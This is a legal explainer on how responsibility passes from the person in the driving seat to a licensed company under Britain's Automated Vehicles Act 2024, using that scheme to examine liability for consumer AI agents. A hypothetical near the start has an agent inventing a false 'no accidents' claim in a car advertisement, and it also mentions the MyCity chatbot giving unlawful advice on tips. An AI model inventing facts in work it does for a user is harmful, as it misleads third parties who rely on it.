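# Transferring legal responsibility from user to system when an AI acts on someone's behalf

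## Automated driving, AI agents and the kinds of legal responsibility

Several countries now allow cars to drive themselves in certain conditions while the person in the driving seat looks away from the road. Lawmakers there had to decide who is legally responsible if the car speeds or hits someone. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, responsibility for how the car drives largely passes from the person in the seat to a named company while an approved system is in control, and returns to the person when they take over again.

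The same problem now arises with AI agents, commercial software that buys things, sends messages and changes files on a person's behalf, and sometimes makes mistakes. No comprehensive liability regime yet exists for these agents, according to the legal magazine Solicitors Journal, and lawyers have not agreed on a standard of liability.

### The levels of driving automation

Engineers describe automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), usually called J3016. SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first issued the document in 2014 and last revised it in September 2026.

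SAE International's *J3016* (2016) defines the "dynamic driving task" as the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there. The task excludes choosing whether, when and where to travel, which *J3016* treats as the strategic side of driving. When the automation fails or reaches its limits, someone or something must perform the "fallback" by carrying on driving or bringing the car to a safe stop. Those limits define the system's operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which it can work by itself, such as a motorway in dry weather below a set speed.

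At Level 0 the car gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking. At Level 1 it handles either steering or speed, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever and whenever a human could. The legal difficulty arises at the levels in between.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system | The human, throughout | The human, immediately |
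| 3 | The system, within its operating domain | The system | The human, after an alert or an evident vehicle fault |
| 4 | The system, within its operating domain | The system | The system |

A typical Level 2 car keeps itself in its lane and holds its distance from the vehicle in front, but the human is still the driver. In a chart for the public, SAE International (2022) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features". If the car drifts towards a barrier, the driver must notice and correct it without waiting for a warning.

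At Level 3 the system takes on the whole driving task, including watching the road, and the human becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces SAE's list of this user's tasks. Before switching the system on, the driver checks that the vehicle is fit to use and judges whether the time is suitable. Afterwards the driver must remain receptive to requests to intervene and respond to them in good time. The driver must also respond to certain breakdowns, even if no alert sounds. A Level 3 user may therefore be free to read where local law permits it, but not to sleep.

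If a Level 4 system meets a situation it cannot handle, it brings the car to a safe stop without needing a human to take over, so everyone inside can be a passenger. Driverless taxis that serve a fixed part of a city are a familiar example.

A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car can look identical from outside, since both steer themselves, but SAE draws a sharp boundary between them. In an interview with SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a contributor to the standard described drawing "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5, and rejected the industry's label "Level 2-Plus". On this view, the person in the driving seat is either required to supervise or not, with no category in between.

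Two other aspects of the scale matter for law. First, the level applies to the feature engaged at the time, not to the car, so one vehicle can pass from Level 2 to Level 3 and back in a single journey. Second, a person's role depends on the system's design, regardless of what that person actually does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of someone using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that manages speed, who neglects to watch the road but is still the driver.

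J3016 has no legal force, and SAE states that it is not a safety standard. A Level 3 label describes how the user and the system divide the work of driving, but not how well the system drives. Legislators have to decide the legal consequences of each division.

### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone over several steps without needing an instruction for each one. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) describes language models as "copilots" that produce content on request and agents as "autopilots" that act. One of Kolt's examples is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

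An AI agent usually works in a loop. The user states a goal. A language model turns the goal into a plan, picks a tool such as a browser, a mail account or a payment service, and uses it. The model then reads the result, adjusts the plan and takes the next step, until it marks the job as done. Errors can occur at any point. Solicitors Journal lists misunderstanding the instruction, calling the wrong tool, exceeding permissions and disclosing confidential data.

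By late 2026 ordinary consumers could buy such agents. OpenAI launched one called Dots in September. Each dot runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that the user sets a goal, chooses what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time; the dot keeps working between conversations. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that dots can also sign in to websites and, for American subscribers, complete purchases with the subscriber's approval. A new screen lets users watch,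 stop or redirect a dot's work, Ortiz adds.

Meta's agent, Muse, became available to American users in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* that it can send emails, book travel, make payments and sell a car. Schenck (2026) explains in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse draws up its own plan for a request and carries it out once authorised, while a separate agent, Sentinel, helps to stop it doing anything online that the user has not approved.

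Both products combine steps that the user approves with steps that the user never sees. A person who approves a refund request may have had no part in finding the policy, reading it or deciding that it applied. While an engaged driving feature has a single level of automation, the amount of human supervision over an agent can change from one step to the next within a single errand.

### The parties

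Suppose a user asks an agent to sell a used car. The agent writes an advertisement falsely stating that the car has never been in an accident. The user never told the agent this. A buyer relies on the advertisement and pays too much.

The *user* is the person who gave the agent its task. The *developer* is the company that trained the underlying model. The *platform operator* runs the agent as a service and sets its tools, permissions and safeguards. With Dots and Muse, one company is both developer and operator, but a start-up can also build its agent on a model it licenses from someone else. The buyer is the *injured third party*, who never agreed to any of the companies' terms. The user, the operator and the developer can divide losses among themselves by contract, but that contract is of little help to someone who is not a party to it.

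If a car dealership had put the agent to work, it would be a *deployer*, meaning a business that uses an agent in its own dealings with customers or others. OpenAI sells deployers a product called Presence for jobs such as resolving billing problems or supporting insurance claims. The business that buys it sets limits on what the agent can do, which actions a person must approve first, and when staff step in. Public bodies are in a similar position when they offer AI systems to residents. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes New York City's MyCity chatbot, which in 2024 told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written.

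MyCity was a single chatbot that only gave advice. Decisions are harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes one agent splitting a task among thousands of specialised subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

An AI agent cannot itself be liable because it is not a legal person. It cannot own money, owe a duty or be sued, so any liability has to fall on a human or an organisation. The word "agent" can mislead because in law it ordinarily means a person with authority to act for someone else.

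### Criminal liability, compensation and regulatory duties

The question of who is "responsible" for an accident can have three answers, though people often ask it as if there were only one. For example, a haulage firm's lorry might go through a red light and injure a cyclist.

The state may prosecute the driver. This is criminal liability, and the penalties include fines, driving bans and prison. It expresses blame and falls on the offender personally, so an insurer can compensate the cyclist but can't take on the driver's ban.

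The cyclist may also claim civil compensation for the injury, even if no one is convicted. An insurer usually pays, so the liable party often does not bear the cost.

A business also owes regulatory duties to a public authority, and these apply before anything goes wrong. A haulage firm has to maintain its lorries and keep records, and the authority can suspend its licence for failing to do so even if no one has had an accident. Similarly, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaching their obligations under the EU's AI Act. These fines, which do not compensate victims, can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

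A change to one of the three kinds of responsibility need not change the others. Britain, for instance, gives the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car immunity from certain criminal offences, and a separate insurance scheme compensates the injured. Solicitors Journal draws a similar distinction in finance. Hong Kong's banking regulator holds bank boards accountable for all AI-driven decisions, but that does not necessarily determine whom a court would order to pay a customer.

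Within civil compensation, the cyclist's lawyer has several possible routes.

- **Negligence** is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care towards a person to whom they owed it. If the lorry driver was looking at a phone, the cyclist can sue the driver for negligence.
- **Strict liability** is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. In Germany the keeper of a vehicle must generally compensate people whom it injures on the road, even if the driver did nothing wrong.
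- **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes. If the lorry ran the light because its brakes had a design fault, the claim lies against the maker. In many countries this liability is strict, but the claimant still has to prove the defect.
- **Vicarious liability** is one person's liability for a wrong done by another who acts for them. The haulage firm pays for its employee's careless driving at work, however carefully it chose and trained that employee.

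More than one of these kinds of responsibility can apply to the same crash. A court may also reduce the cyclist's award if the cyclist was partly at fault, for example by riding at night without lights. Lawyers call this contributory fault.

None of these routes fits an AI agent perfectly. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by a legal person, which the agent is not, though it seems the natural choice because the agent acts for someone much as an employee does. Negligence requires deciding what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour its user cannot really predict. Product liability depends on whether the agent was defective, and a single false sentence in an advertisement may not be enough to establish that.

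### The question, and why driving law helps with it

The seller in the example chose the task, but the agent wrote the sentence about accidents. Who should be responsible when a user chooses the task but not the steps, and one of the steps goes wrong?

There is a reasonable case against both the user and the company. The user decided to delegate, stood to gain from the sale and could have read the advertisement before it went up. The company shaped how the agent writes advertisements and is the only party able to stop it inventing facts in later ones. Responsibility depends partly on how far the instruction (what the user asked for and permitted) can be separated from the execution (how the agent carried it out), which is not always easy. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether the instruction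 contains unstated limits on how the agent may do it. The vaguer the request, the more of the outcome the agent determines, but a user who makes a reckless request has also done something wrong.

Driving law already contains a version of this separation. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task, and nobody thinks a taxi passenger should be prosecuted because the driver ran a red light. In a Level 3 car, the same person can be the driver, then something close to a passenger, then the driver again. Lawmakers who wanted to permit such cars had to specify when responsibility leaves the human, which company takes it on, what the human must still do in the meantime and how much warning the human gets before it returns. The British Act sets out those answers in detail, which makes it a useful model to test against AI agents.

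Automated driving had an easier starting point than AI agents, though, because a car performs one kind of task and traffic law already defines most of what counts as doing it badly. An agent might sell a car and rewrite a company's files on the same day, and much of that work has no equivalent of the traffic code.

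## Britain's user-in-charge: when the person in the driving seat is not liable

British traffic law makes the driver responsible for following most rules about how a car moves, and many offences require no proof of carelessness. A motorist who switched on a Level 3 system and started watching a film would commit an offence whenever the software exceeded a speed limit, if the law still counted them as an ordinary driver.

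*Automated Vehicles* (2022) recommended a new legal status, the user-in-charge, for the person in the driving seat, with an immunity from offences that arise from driving. It was the final report of a four-year review by two official law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Its main reason for the immunity was that the state cannot fairly prosecute people for failing to pay attention to the driving if the authorities have told them they need not. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that responded to the consultation, added that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to keep watching the road, which would defeat one purpose of the technology and put buyers off. In the first consultation, launched in 2018, 110 of the 139 respondents who answered the question supported the role.

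Parliament adopted the idea in sections 46 to 52 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. No court has yet applied these sections, because the government has not brought them into force.

### Who counts as a user-in-charge

Under section 46, a person is the user-in-charge of a vehicle only while all of these conditions hold:

- the vehicle has government authorisation as an automated vehicle, with a feature authorised for use with a user-in-charge;
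- that feature is engaged;
- the person is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it.

The authorisation requirement excludes driver assistance, however good. The *Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government's official commentary on the Act, confirm that a vehicle without authorised self-driving technology still needs a human driver, who remains responsible for controlling it.

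Each authorisation must specify how a feature is engaged and disengaged, and under section 44(5) that specification determines whether the feature is legally "engaged". The Law Commissions wanted a feature to count as engaged even after it had broken down, so that the user would not be liable if the car lost power and rolled down a hill. The Act has no general rule to that effect and leaves the point to each authorisation.

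The user must also be inside the vehicle. The Law Commissions first suggested that a user-in-charge could stand outside as long as the vehicle stayed in direct sight. Respondents objected, and the law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that a person might see a vehicle without seeing the road ahead of it. The Commissions accepted that someone who has got out is likely to turn away and do something else. They also decided that a licensed company should be responsible in cases such as a worker walking beside a slow self-driving refuse lorry and responding to its alerts.

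A person who takes the wheel stops being the user-in-charge at that moment and becomes an ordinary driver.

### The immunity

Under section 47(2), a person who was the user-in-charge at the time of the act commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", such as speeding or running a red light. Section 54 confirms that the immunity covers the most serious driving offences in the Road Traffic Act 1988, including dangerous driving and causing death by dangerous driving. Under section 52(6), it also covers conduct that leads only to a penalty charge, such as driving in a bus lane.

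Under section 47(4), for example, the use of signals and lights is part of how a vehicle is driven, but the driver's condition and qualifications are not. Many cases in between are uncertain. The Law Commissions distinguished "dynamic" driving, which means watching the surroundings and responding with the controls, from a driver's other duties. After a collision, for instance, stopping the car is dynamic, but exchanging details with the other party is not. The Commissions admitted that this distinction is hard to apply across British driving offences, which have built up over 90 years with little consistency, and suggested adding two lists of common offences to the general principle.

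Parliament enacted the principle without the lists. The government accepts in the *Explanatory Notes* that courts will have to decide whether the immunity covers offences the Act does not mention, unless a minister settles the point by regulations under section 50. Those regulations can amend only traffic legislation from the same parliamentary session as the Act or earlier. The immunity applies to later legislation unless that legislation clearly provides otherwise.

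The immunity can also protect someone who has stopped being the user-in-charge. In an example from the Law Commissions, a car that is driving itself turns the wrong way into a one-way street. The person in the seat takes over and is now driving the wrong way, which is an offence in itself. Section 47(3) protects this person if the offence results from something the vehicle did while driving itself, and does not also result from the person's own later driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

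The government usually describes this rule more narrowly. Both the *Explanatory Notes* and the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on implementing the Act, refer to offences that careful and competent driving could not have avoided. The statutory wording is deliberately more lenient to the driver. The Law Commissions had first proposed a "could not have avoided" test, but the Bar Council, which represents barristers, objected that acceptable driving covers a range of skill. Another respondent described someone who looks up from another activity, sees an imminent collision and grabs the wheel without time to take in the scene. That person's best efforts may be worse than those of a driver who had been watching the road, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to improve them. Under the final wording, a court can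 treat the suddenness of the handover as one of the circumstances.

### When the immunity does not apply

Section 48 contains four exceptions to the user's immunity. The most important applies after a transition demand, the vehicle's timed request that the user take control. Once the vehicle has issued a valid demand and the transition period ends, section 48(1) removes the immunity for any later offence, whether or not the user has touched the controls.

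Ignoring a demand to take over is not an offence in itself. If the car pulls over and parks legally, the user has committed no crime. But the Law Commissions expected early systems to stop gradually in their own lane, and stopping unnecessarily in a live motorway lane is a crime. It might also amount to careless or even dangerous driving. The Commissions chose to make the user's liability depend on the consequences, so that missing a demand would matter less as vehicles became safer at stopping without help.

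Section 48(2) limits this exception. The government must set authorisation requirements designed to ensure that a vehicle deals safely with a user who fails to take over in time. If the vehicle breaches those requirements and the offence results from the breach, the user keeps the immunity even after the transition period ends. For example, a user who misses a demand to take over may have to answer for an offence caused by the car making a planned stop in lane, but not for one caused by the car veering across the carriageway.

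Some users will miss a demand because they have had a stroke or a heart attack. Sections 46 to 52 contain no defence for them, so they must rely on general criminal law, which the Law Commissions found unsatisfactory. In England and Wales, one diabetic defendant who had taken insulin without eating could plead automatism, a defence for involuntary conduct that leads to acquittal, while another who had failed to take insulin had to plead insanity. Scots law appeared to make no provision for a driver who has a heart attack. The Commissions recommended a specific defence for users-in-charge in Scotland and hoped for wider reform in England and Wales.

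Parking and tolls are simpler. Under section 48(3), a user who voluntarily leaves the vehicle is responsible for where it is standing, even if the system chose the spot. Under section 48(4), the user is also responsible for unpaid tolls and road charges. The Law Commissions reasoned that choosing a lane is part of driving but choosing a route is not, a distinction close to the one in SAE's J3016. On this view, straying into a bus lane is a driving error, but the user is responsible for checking whether the journey enters London's congestion charge zone.

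The last exception, in section 48(5) and (6), covers tampering. It applies only if the feature is engaged outside its authorised locations and circumstances, and the user either caused this by deliberately interfering with the vehicle's equipment (including software) or knew that someone else had done so. The Law Commissions gave the example of a user blowing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor to engage a system designed not to work in freezing weather.

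Users remain immune if they make an honest mistake about when the system can be used. For example, a user is still immune if the car lets them engage the system in rain that is too heavy for it. French law is stricter and protects drivers only if they engaged the system in line with its terms of use. Several respondents wanted a similar limit in Britain, but the Law Commissions rejected it because manufacturers could write ever longer terms to deflect responsibility, and users would have to judge whether rain was moderate or heavy. The Commissions thought it more realistic to require that the system not operate outside its limits. A company that takes over responsibility therefore cannot rely on its terms of use to shift that responsibility back to the user.

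### What stays with the user

Section 49(1) treats the user-in-charge as the driver for everything outside the immunity. The user needs a valid licence and must obey the limits on alcohol and drugs, so a drunk person cannot lawfully use a Level 3 car to get home. The Law Commissions also expected users to carry insurance, keep the vehicle roadworthy, secure its load, make sure that child passengers wear seatbelts, and report accidents. Existing case law provides a defence for someone who failed to report a collision because they were absorbed in a film and never noticed it, but the accused has to prove that they did not know.

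The user counts as the driver, but under section 49(2)(b) the law does not treat the user as having caused something that the vehicle did by itself, so the user keeps the immunity.

A user who moves to the back seat keeps these duties under section 49(3) until someone else takes charge or the feature is disengaged. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in position to control it, unless it has a feature authorised for that purpose and a licensed operator oversees the journey. But the user's immunity appears to end with the move, because section 47(2) protects only a user-in-charge and a person in the back seat no longer meets that definition.

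A user-in-charge faces the heaviest penalties for the state of the vehicle. Ordinarily, a driver who sets off in an obviously unsafe vehicle can be guilty of dangerous driving. In *R v Crossman*, a 1986 case cited by the Law Commissions, the court convicted a driver of causing death by reckless driving after he set off with a badly secured load that fell from the trailer and killed a pedestrian. The Commissions thought that a user-in-charge who did the same deserved the same punishment. They also wanted to assure users that nobody could prosecute them for dangerous driving while the car drove itself. An existing offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition was too minor to provide the same punishment, with a usual maximum fine of £2,500.

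Section 54 resolves this by creating a separate offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. The danger must have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was engaged, so a fault that develops later does not count. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five years if the vehicle's condition causes a serious injury and to life if it causes a death.

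The immunity covers only criminal offences and penalty charges. Compensation depends on ordinary civil law and an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. As 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains, the 2018 Act makes the insurer directly liable to the victim if the vehicle was driving itself, but otherwise leaves the law on user and manufacturer liability unchanged. A user-in-charge who cannot be prosecuted might therefore still face a civil claim.

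### Who has to prove what

Under section 51(2), a person who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that the offence did not take place after a transition period had expired. This is an exception, since in most criminal trials the accused does not have to prove anything.

A user who missed a demand and blames the vehicle for what it did next has a lighter burden. Under section 51(3), they need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then prove the contrary beyond reasonable doubt. Section 51 places no burden on the user over parking, tolls or tampering, so the prosecution would presumably have to prove those exceptions in the usual way.

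Much of the evidence will be in the vehicle's electronic records, which the user may not control. In a December 2025 statement to the UK Parliament, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, transport minister Lord Hendy said that insurers will need timestamped data showing whether the system was active. The Department for Transport says authorisation rules could require companies to give users information about the vehicle, but sections 46 to 52 do not entitle an accused person to the records. A user who cannot obtain them may struggle to prove that they were not driving.

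Users also depend on others to tell them whether a car is still authorised. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and under section 9(6) the change can take effect as soon as it notifies the company. Without section 51(4) and (5), someone on a motorway at that moment would lose the immunity without knowing it. Under those provisions, if a person could not reasonably be expected to know about the change and used the vehicle in reliance on the old authorisation, the immunity and its exceptions apply as though the change had never happened. Section 9(8) also obliges the government to set requirements that make unknowing use less likely.

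### Four incidents around a ten-second demand

The Act does not fix the length of the transition period. United Nations rules on automated lane keeping require at least ten seconds, according to the Department for Transport, so this example uses ten. Suppose a car on a motorway issues a valid demand at zero seconds and the transition period ends at ten. Each row below is a separate journey.

| Time | What happens | Who answers | Provision |
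|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The car exceeds the speed limit | The company, to its regulator | Section 47(2) |
| 6 seconds | The car swerves into the next lane before the user has taken over | The company, to its regulator | Section 47(2) |
| 8 seconds | The user takes control, and a crash that they cannot avoid follows at 9 seconds | The company, to its regulator, if the user drove as well as one could reasonably expect | Section 47(3) |
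| 14 seconds | The user has not responded, and the car is in a collision | The user, unless the vehicle breached the requirement to cope safely | Section 48(1) and (2) |

Nobody is convicted of speeding for the incident before the demand. The car has instead committed a "traffic infraction". The government can penalise the authorised self-driving entity, the company answerable for how the vehicle drives, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation.

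The company is also responsible for the swerve at six seconds, because authorisation requirements must aim to ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally throughout the transition period. If the user had seized the wheel and caused the swerve, they would have been controlling the car and would be responsible like any other driver, unless section 47(3) applied.

At 14 seconds the outcome depends on why the collision happened. If the car stopped in its lane, as its authorisation allowed, and a van ran into it, the user has no immunity against a charge such as stopping on a motorway, though the prosecution must still prove the offence. A defence lawyer might invoke section 49(2)(b) and argue that the vehicle stopped without any decision by the user, but it is unclear how far that argument would succeed. If the car should have slowed down but instead drove into the vehicle ahead,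 in breach of its authorisation requirements, section 48(2) restores the user's immunity and the company is answerable.

The handover at eight seconds shows a possible flaw in the drafting. A crash at nine seconds falls inside the transition period, so section 48(1) cannot apply. At 11 seconds the period would have ended, and on a literal reading section 48(1) would remove protection from a user who had taken over in good time. Parliament can hardly have intended this, since the Law Commissions designed the defence for the period immediately after a handover, and in the *Explanatory Notes* the government justifies the exception by pointing to drivers who do not take back control. A court would probably try to avoid the literal result, but it would be safer for Parliament to correct the wording.

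### Permitted activities, training and commencement

The Department for Transport explains that a user-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat while the car drives, but may use the car's built-in screen because it will switch off automatically when the vehicle issues a transition demand. Using a mobile phone is still banned. Sections 46 to 52 do not themselves list what the user may do.

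In the call for evidence, which ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, the department asked whether it should lift any existing bans on activities other than driving, and what evidence there is that people can safely resume control afterwards. It also asked whether users need specific training, what that training should cover, and how often they should repeat it or take a test. Finally, it asked how to inform users when a vehicle's authorisation changes.

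Rules on permitted distractions and user training could affect liability as well as safety. Section 47(3) compares a person who has just taken over with a careful and competent driver in the circumstances, which would presumably include any distraction the law allowed. Permitting distractions could therefore lower what a court expects of the user, while a training requirement might raise it.

Progress since then has been slow. GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that the government planned to consult again in the second half of 2026, after drafting the rules. As of 28 July 2026, the government had not yet published a formal response to the call for evidence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

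The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law on 20 May 2024, but under section 99 almost all of it takes effect only on dates that a minister appoints. Ministers have started with other parts:

- On 1 January 2026, existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts expanded to cover software, as Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records.
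- On 15 May 2026, most of the rules on permits for self-driving taxi and bus services began.
- On 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict the use of words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in marketing to vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves, Simmons & Simmons report.

The user-in-charge rules are not yet in force, and as of December 2026 no one in Britain appears to qualify as a user-in-charge. The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, marks sections 46 to 52 as "prospective", meaning that they have no start date. Under section 2(10), the government also cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve that statement first. The consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026),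 published the next day, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. Even if a minister brought section 46 into force immediately, no car could meet its first condition until Parliament had approved the principles and the government had authorised the car.

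## The company that takes over responsibility: authorisation, licensing and insurance

If the law only protected the person in the driving seat, nobody would be responsible for how the car drove. Britain therefore requires a company to take on that responsibility first. Under section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must set rules to ensure that every authorised vehicle has a named company, called an authorised self-driving entity, at all times. If that company ceases to exist and is not replaced, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, after which a human must drive the car.

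### The authorised self-driving entity

The Act does not say which company this must be. It could be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, if it accepts general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when driving itself. The Department for Transport says this responsibility lasts for the vehicle's lifetime, so a company that sells a self-driving car in 2028 might still have to maintain its software in 2040.

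Section 6 also aims to ensure that the company is of good repute, financially sound and competent. In its call for evidence on implementing the Act, the Department for Transport suggested how to judge each quality, but it has not settled the rules. Good repute is already a test for bus and lorry operators, and someone with unspent convictions for serious offences would fail it. To show competence, a company might have to submit a documented safety management system that shows who is responsible for what.

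The financial test is meant to show that the company can afford to update its software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator, and pay any penalties or redress. The department suggests that a company could rely on a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance, and that the amount required could depend on how many vehicles it puts on the road. A low requirement would help start-ups enter the market but increase the risk that the responsible company runs out of money.

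### Authorising each feature

Before authorising a vehicle, the government must decide that it passes the "self-driving test" in section 1 of the Act. The vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and be capable of doing so safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A system fails if someone has to watch the road ready to intervene, so driver assistance cannot qualify.

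An authorisation can cover one vehicle or a whole type, but it must identify each feature that passes the test. Section 4 requires it to specify how to engage and disengage each feature, whether the feature needs a user-in-charge, and the locations and circumstances in which it passes, which are the legal form of its operating domain. One car might have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that works with nobody inside. The government would have to assess each separately, and the authorisation would have to make clear which feature, if any, was engaged at a given moment.

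The Vehicle Certification Agency, a government body, will check that the vehicle meets general technical standards (type approval) and will also handle authorisation. An authorisation takes effect when the government enters it in a public register, which names the responsible company.

A car can pass the authorisation test and then drive differently after a software update. The Department for Transport has asked when a change to a car's software or functions should require a new authorisation, but has not yet decided.

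### The "careful and competent" standard

Section 2 of the Act requires a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall.

The draft statement, published on 17 June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. The department argues that this is already better than average, since the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also notes that a draft United Nations regulation uses a similar standard, and that nobody has defined a higher one that can be measured. Extra British requirements could delay the technology and its safety benefits.

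Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for a machine that never drinks or gets tired. The consultation cites research suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. It also cites a report by Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, of 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If those results carried over to Britain, a company could meet a higher standard, but they come from one operator in American cities. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that American safety results would hold on London's complex road network.

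The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. A small trial fleet cannot produce enough data for a statistically reliable comparison, and collision figures only become available after the cars are on the road. The draft instead describes how a vehicle should behave, which examiners can test in advance. Its ten principles say that self-driving vehicles should:

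1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times, including during unexpected events;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
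8. respond safely to the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits for which they were designed;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The tenth principle also states that comparisons with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances, and that the British drivers in the data should be sober, attentive and law-abiding. Otherwise a company could make its system look good by comparing it with bad drivers.

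Some of the principles are hard to apply to a single vehicle. An examiner can test whether a car responds to a police officer, but the sixth principle depends partly on what happens to pedestrians and cyclists across the country. The draft does not cover the safety of handing control back to a user-in-charge, which it leaves to other rules.

As of December 2026, three months after the consultation closed, the government does not appear to have published a final statement, so the principles remain a draft without legal effect.

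### What the company must tell the regulator

A regulator depends on the company for much of the evidence about how its vehicles drive. Sections 14 to 27 of the Act create something close to a duty of candour, though the Act does not use that phrase. The government can require a company to collect and share data, and to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. When investigating an incident, the government can demand documents or require the company to arrange interviews with staff, including staff abroad. Prosecutors generally cannot use a person's answers against them, except in cases that are mainly about false or withheld information.

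Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety-relevant information, or fails to provide safety-relevant information when required. It has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The nominated individual is guilty of the same offence unless they prove that they took such precautions themselves. A senior manager is guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

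The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years under section 25 if someone is killed or seriously injured. Suppose a company hides test results showing that its cars often fail to see pedestrians at dusk, and one of them later kills a pedestrian at dusk. It is enough for the prosecution to prove that the results would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of incident, even if it can't prove that disclosure would have prevented the death. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that the concealment no longer had any significant effect on the risk.

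### Regulatory sanctions

The company is not charged with the driver's offence. If a car speeds while driving itself, section 44 of the Act treats the vehicle as having committed a "traffic infraction", meaning something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. The regulator must assume that it cannot prove anything about that hypothetical person's state of mind. Speeding therefore counts as an infraction, but an act that is criminal only if the driver intended it does not.

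The infraction allows the government to use any of these sanctions against the company:

| Sanction | Effect | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | The company must take specified steps to make similar infractions less likely | 34 |
| Redress notice | The company must put right or compensate for harm or inconvenience to road users | 35 |
| Monetary penalty | The company must pay a fine to the government | 36 |
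| Variation, suspension or withdrawal | The government changes the terms of the authorisation or removes it | 8 |

The same sanctions are available if the company breaches its authorisation requirements, even if no car has broken a traffic rule. A fine for a continuing breach can grow each day.

The government can legally suspend an authorisation after a single infraction, but the Department for Transport expects the regulator to begin with advice and warnings, then consider how serious the incident was, what caused it and whether it had happened before. Suspension could have much wider consequences than a driving ban, because an authorisation can cover every car of a given type. The government must normally hear the company's case first, but in an emergency it can suspend immediately and hear the case afterwards. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

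The government has not yet set the maximum fine. The Department for Transport offers three models: a share of turnover (the limit in gas regulation is 10 per cent), a fixed sum, or whichever of the two is higher. British data protection law uses the third, with a limit of £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. A low fixed limit would matter little to a large carmaker.

The Law Commissions preferred these sanctions to prosecution because criminal cases can be slow, expensive and uncertain. A compliance notice can also require a company to correct the same fault in every car it is responsible for, which punishing one driver cannot do. However, a company may avoid a criminal conviction for driving that could send a human to prison. Part 1 of the Act does not exempt companies from general criminal law, so a company might still be prosecuted after a death, for example for corporate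 manslaughter.

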